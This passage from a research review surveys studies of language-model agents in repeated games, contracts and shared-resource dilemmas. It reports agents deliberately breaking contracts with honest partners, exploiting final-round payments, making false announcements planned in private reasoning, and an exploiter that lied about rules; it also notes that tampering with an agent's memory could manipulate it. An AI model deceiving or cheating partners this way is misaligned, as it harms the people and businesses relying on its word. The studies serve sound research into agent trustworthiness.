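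A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [sum over earlier rounds k of γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k)].

- A₁(t) is the agent's advantage, meaning how much better it did from round t onwards than in comparable games. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only this term.
- A₂(t) is the same figure for the other player. It is positive if the other player did better than usual after the agent's move.
- The sum in brackets adds up the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more. It is positive if the game has been going well for the agent and negative if it has been going badly.
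- β (beta) sets the strength of the added term, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor.

The added term multiplies how the agent has fared by how its move affects the other player. The product has four possible signs.

| How the game has gone for the agent | Move helps the other player | Move hurts the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Well | More likely | Less likely |
| Badly | Less likely | More likely |

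This is reciprocity, written into the training method instead of into a rule for playing. Suppose the other player defected last round, which gave the agent an advantage of −2. Retaliating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and −3 for the other player. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, the credit for retaliating is

−1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (−3) × (0.9 × −2) = −1 + 2.43 = 1.43.

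Advantage Alignment encourages this retaliation, whereas ordinary training would discourage it because it lowered the agent's own score. If the last round had gone well for the agent, with an advantage of 2, the same arithmetic would encourage a move that lowered the agent's score by 1 point and raised the other player's by 3.

The method needs both players' rewards during training, but the trained agent plays without seeing the other player's rewards or private information. Piche and colleagues also needed two practical additions. The agent played half of its training games against an earlier version of itself, so that it didn't adapt only to its own latest habits. They also compared games that shared the same random draws, to separate the effect of a move from luck.

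They removed each part in turn and trained each version three times. Without the added term, the agents turned greedy in every run and averaged 1.0 per round in the prisoner's dilemma instead of 2.96. Without earlier versions as opponents, the agents turned greedy in Split No-Comm, a game in which players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Without the matched comparisons, the agents barely learned anything in Trust-and-Split.

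### How secure were the trained agents?

In Trust-and-Split, agents trained to maximise the two players' total points got 17.5 points per round against trained defectors, which got 50.6. Advantage Alignment agents got 26.2 against the same kind of defector, which got 30.0. The next table converts these and the other match results into Lerer and Peysakhovich's three measures: the score with a copy, the score against a defector compared with what another defector would get, and how much more a partner gets by cooperating than by defecting.

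| Agent | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained cooperator | 49.9 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Trained defector | 27.5 | 0 | −10.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | −1.3 | 7.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents gave up some cooperation with each other, but they lost far less to defectors and gave a partner a clear reason to cooperate. An exploiter may gain much less than its victim loses. In the first row, an opponent that defected on the trained cooperators earned only 0.7 points more per round than by cooperating, but lowered the cooperators' score by more than 32.

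A strict tit-for-tat player would give up the coins to a defector in only one round, losing an average of 2.5 points, or 0.25 per round over ten rounds. The trained agents still lost 1.3 points per round, about five times as much, so they must have made other mistakes.

Piche and colleagues also trained a new exploiter against the fixed Advantage Alignment agents. Unlike the one that faced GPT-OSS-120B, it learned to cooperate, because it couldn't find a strategy with a higher payoff. As with any trained exploiter, this shows only that one learning method failed to find a weakness.

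Training was unreliable. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split produced greedy agents, whose scores are included in the averages. If those two earned 27.5 with copies of themselves, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50. The successful agents therefore typically cooperated better than the table's averages suggest, but a developer who trained only one agent would have had about a one-in-four chance of getting a greedy one.

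The failed runs may also explain why the Advantage Alignment agents got 44.9 points when paired with unconditional cooperators, while their partners got only 37.1. If the two greedy agents exploited those partners as fully as trained defectors did, the other six agents would have gotten about 43 points and their partners about 44, which would not be exploitation. In Split No-Comm, the same correction still leaves the successful agents with about 131 points and their cooperative partners with about 114, and nothing in the training method discourages agents from exploiting a partner who never retaliates.

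It is unclear how well the method works on models other than Qwen-2.5, which dates from 2024. When the researchers tried it on Olmo 3 7B, another small model, without retuning the settings, all three runs broke down and the model's answers became malformed. The method is also sensitive to the strength setting β. The agents turn greedy if β is too low, and if it is too high, an agent can increase the added term by doing badly itself, because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one.

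A simple instruction did not replace training. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what that meant in each game. The model reciprocated in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't cooperate robustly in the other two games, where it first had to work out what counted as a defection.

### Models that retaliate and also cheat

Sajja and colleagues tested much newer models in their contract experiments: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all with high reasoning effort. Separately from the negotiations, they gave each model 180 ready-made supply contracts to carry out, as customer and as supplier. Some opponents cheated from the start. Others honoured the contract until the model broke it and then stopped dealing with the model, following the grim trigger strategy.

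The models did well against the open cheats: they stopped honouring the contract in 89.5 to 100 percent of games where the other side broke it first. But they also broke contracts with cooperative partners, in 16 to 90 percent of games depending on the model and its role. The table shows the results for suppliers, with profits in dollars. The last row shows a program that honours the contract as long as the other side does.

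| Supplier | Broke the contract first with a cooperative customer | Profit from that customer | Profit from a customer who never paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 53.9 | −19.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 40.7 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 54.7 | 0 |
| Honest program | 2.8% | 49.0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 broke contracts with honest customers most often. It also lost the most to the dishonest customer, because it kept buying ingredients for the orders even though that customer hadn't paid. An agent can therefore be both untrustworthy and too trusting. Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the fewest contracts of the three but still earned less than the honest program.

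As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90 percent of games, more often than any other model. The contract ends with a payment week, so nobody can retaliate if the customer keeps the money. This is the last-round problem from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. By exploiting it, the model averaged 366.1, about 6 percent more than the honest program's 343.8.

Some violations were accidental, since ingredients could spoil or deliveries could fall short. In a preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning, done with help from another language model, 93.6 percent of customer violations were classified as deliberate, compared with 55.6 percent of supplier violations. But difficulty doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the models broke contracts about as often when the terms could be met 95 percent of the time as when they could be met 55 percent of the time.

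How often the models broke contracts depended heavily on their instructions. In the main experiment, the researchers told the models only to maximise their own results. When they prohibited the models from breaking a contract first, or told them that they would deal with the same partner again, violations fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent of games. The models' results also fell, to roughly the honest program's level for customers and well below it for suppliers. A business running such an agent would therefore have a financial reason to leave these instructions out.

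The models were less careful about which contracts they accepted. In 162 negotiations with one another, they reached 159 agreements, and about 15 percent of the contracts left at least one side worse off than having no deal. The risk grew with uncertainty. In one setting with unpredictable prices and deliveries, both sides benefited on average in only three of the nine pairings of models. No contract negotiated under the ordinary instructions included a contingency clause, although the models could have added one that ended the deal after a violation. These bad deals arose without an exploiter, because both sides misjudged what they were agreeing to.

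### When models disagree about promises

Shi and colleagues studied what happens when models can make promises but don't have to keep them. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds, with 20 repetitions of each setting. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, then announced what it would do, then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

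The clearest case of exploitation came in the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But an individual always does better by ordering the expensive meal, which guarantees at least 2 points. The table shows how a single Llama agent fared among four agents of another kind.

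| Other four agents | Llama, announcing first | Llama, announcing last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | −0.10 |

The others announced that they would order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. Llama responded to the announcements by ordering the cheap meal. Its payoff stayed far below its security value for all ten rounds, even though it saw after every round that the others had broken their word. Speaking last made its results worse, because the extra information it heard consisted of more false promises.

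Five Llama agents playing together averaged 2.99 points, almost the maximum, while five GPT-5.2 agents averaged 2. As with GPT-4 in Welfare Diplomacy, the model that scored best with copies of itself was also highly vulnerable to other agents. A company that tested its agents only with one another would have picked the one that other companies' agents could exploit most easily.

How often an agent breaks its promises is, on its own, a poor measure of harm. The five Llama agents broke theirs 98.4 percent of the time, but they did so by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, which helped everybody. GPT-5.2 broke its promises 96.7 percent of the time by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. Honest agents can also do poorly. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both soon stopped lying, announced the expensive meal, and earned 2 points each.

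In the settings with the most broken promises, more than 90 percent of them already appeared in the agent's private plan. This suggests calculation more than a change of mind. But each agent was told to plan its action and its announcement as separate questions, and that the plan would stay private, which may have prompted the idea that the two could differ. The written plan also isn't a reliable record of how a model reaches its decision. How often agents broke promises depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in a game where the group's reward depended on its least hard-working member, but broke 61.9 percent of them in a game where one volunteer had to make a sacrifice for the whole group.

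### Is the risk shifting from being exploited to exploiting?

Tewolde and colleagues tested older and newer models on the same games, which makes the comparison fairer than one across separate studies. The models were GPT-4o (from May 2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma.

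In one-round games, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the older model, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. On a scale where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates, GPT-4o averaged −0.13 and the others averaged between 0.09 and 0.14. The newer models gained slightly from GPT-4o's cooperation, and GPT-4o would have done better by defecting.

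This supports the idea of a shift, but only for the simplest vulnerability, cooperating with someone who has no reason to cooperate back. Llama 4 Maverick is nearly a year newer than GPT-4o and still trusted empty promises. The newest models in the contract study faced only open cheating. None faced an exploiter like the one that played thousands of practice games against GPT-OSS-120B, lied about the rules, and beat it. It is therefore too early to treat exploitation as a solved problem for recent models.

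The evidence that models exploit others is stronger, though it depends on their instructions. In all three sets of tests, the researchers told the agents to pursue their own results. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best way to follow that instruction and also the cautious choice, so defecting there is weak evidence of how an agent would treat a partner it could rely on. The contract study is more worrying because the partner had already kept its side of the deal.

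All of this happened in simulations, where an agent's losses harmed nobody. Piche and colleagues describe a real case from 2025, when programs collecting data for language models overloaded small code-hosting websites and knocked some offline. That was a tragedy of the commons, in which many users ruin a shared resource by each taking too much. It doesn't show whether an agent that buys or sells for a customer would resist a skilled and dishonest negotiator.

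### Agents with long memories

A longer record of play can make cooperation between language models collapse, even when no one is trying to exploit them. Yet a longer record should also help an agent recognise an exploiter. CAPRI, for example, needs three rounds of history to tell who started a conflict.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. They used seven open models, among them GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B, which are now one or more generations old. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the other ten, it stayed at 95 percent or more. GPT-OSS-20B had one of the steepest declines in the prisoner's dilemma, where its cooperation fell from 92.1 percent with two visible rounds to 20.6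 percent with 80.

The researchers suspect that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, which stays in the visible record for many rounds and invites more defection. The agent drifts towards grim trigger, though no one chose that strategy. In one test, they kept the record the same length but replaced its contents with invented rounds of cooperation. Much of the cooperation returned, so the record's contents had caused the loss of cooperation, rather than its length alone.

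That test also points to a security problem. If invented history can restore an agent's cooperation, an opponent who can alter the record could betray the agent and then win back its cooperation the same way. An agent that defends itself by remembering past defections is therefore vulnerable to anyone who can tamper with its memory.

Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points across the four games, although all the examples came from one of those games. Because the model played with copies of itself, higher cooperation isn't evidence of greater security. An agent that always focuses on long-term benefits may also keep cooperating with a partner who will never provide any.

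### One uncooperative agent in a group

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) tested groups of four agents that shared a resource such as a fish stock. In each of up to 12 rounds, the agents talked, agreed on limits and then decided how much to take. The researchers made one agent uncooperative in one of six ways, including greed, deception, threats and panic buying. A separate program planned that agent's messages and how much it would take, chose plans that were persuasive and hard to detect, and revised them after every round.

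According to the paper's summary, cooperative groups always survived all 12 rounds and groups with an uncooperative member could collapse within one to seven rounds, but the detailed results are less consistent.

| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
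| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the two GPT models had perfect cooperative groups. Mistral 7B exhausted the resource in the first round even without a troublemaker. All six models are old, and most were small or inexpensive for their time, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models. But groups of the stronger models still lost at least half their survival time to one troublemaker. This fits the earlier analysis of the common pool, in which the other three members can't retaliate by taking more without hurting one another.

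The uncooperative agent probably hurt itself too. In cooperative groups of GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini, each agent collected 120 units. With one uncooperative member, the average fell to 55 for GPT-5-mini and 48 for GPT-4.1-mini. If the other three agents took equal shares, the reported inequality implies that the uncooperative one collected only about 100. On average, it therefore behaved more like an adversary than an opportunist, and a defence that relies on the other side's self-interest may not work against such an agent.

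One of the six "uncooperative" behaviours was punishing members who broke the rules, even when this also harmed the punisher. It did the least damage of the six because it occurred only when another agent took too much. Groups with a greedy member lacked this kind of response.

### Mediators and contracts as protection

Designers can also change the game instead of making each agent harder to exploit. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to do this, using the same six models. In the table, as before, 0 is the result of universal defection and 1 is the result of universal cooperation. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models that scored well became more common.

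| Change to the game | Average result | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with a record of their own recent moves | 0.32 | – |
| New partners, with a record that also covers earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract with payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A mediator is a third party that can play on an agent's behalf according to a published plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan could be to cooperate if both players hand over their decision and to defect if only one does. An agent that delegates gets 3 points if the other player also delegates. If the other player doesn't, the mediator defects, so the agent gets at least 1 point. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting. It also avoids the one-point loss that tit-for-tat risks. One drawback is that this mediator exploits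 anyone who cooperates without delegating.

A contract changes the payoffs. For example, both players might agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator must give the cooperator 3 points.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Agent defects | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns the agent 3 points whatever the other player does, so its security value rises from 1 to 3. Any payment above 2 points makes cooperating better than defecting against both cooperators and defectors. These payments were automatic, unlike the supply contracts, which a party could ignore, so a contract like this requires someone with the power to collect the payments.

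The models in the experiment had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and then vote on them, which the newer models usually managed. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 percent of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. One good proposal was often enough, because the group needed to adopt only one. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B didn't consistently delegate even to a mediator that had won the vote, which is the main reason mediators did worse than contracts in the mixed group.

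Reputation was the weakest protection. The models almost always defected against partners who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Adding information about a partner's earlier partners made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the models had trouble handling the longer record. In theory, this information helps to separate justified from unjustified defections.

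The selection results are encouraging. In the unmodified games, the same selection process removed the more cooperative models, but with these mechanisms in place, agents that looked after their own interests ended up cooperating. However, the selection was among only six ready-made models, and Tewolde and colleagues leave open how well the mechanisms would work against agents built or trained to exploit them.

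Agents can also exploit each other through payments. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in this setting. A contract can guarantee that both sides cooperate and still let one of them take most of the proceeds, so an agent needs to judge the terms before it accepts.
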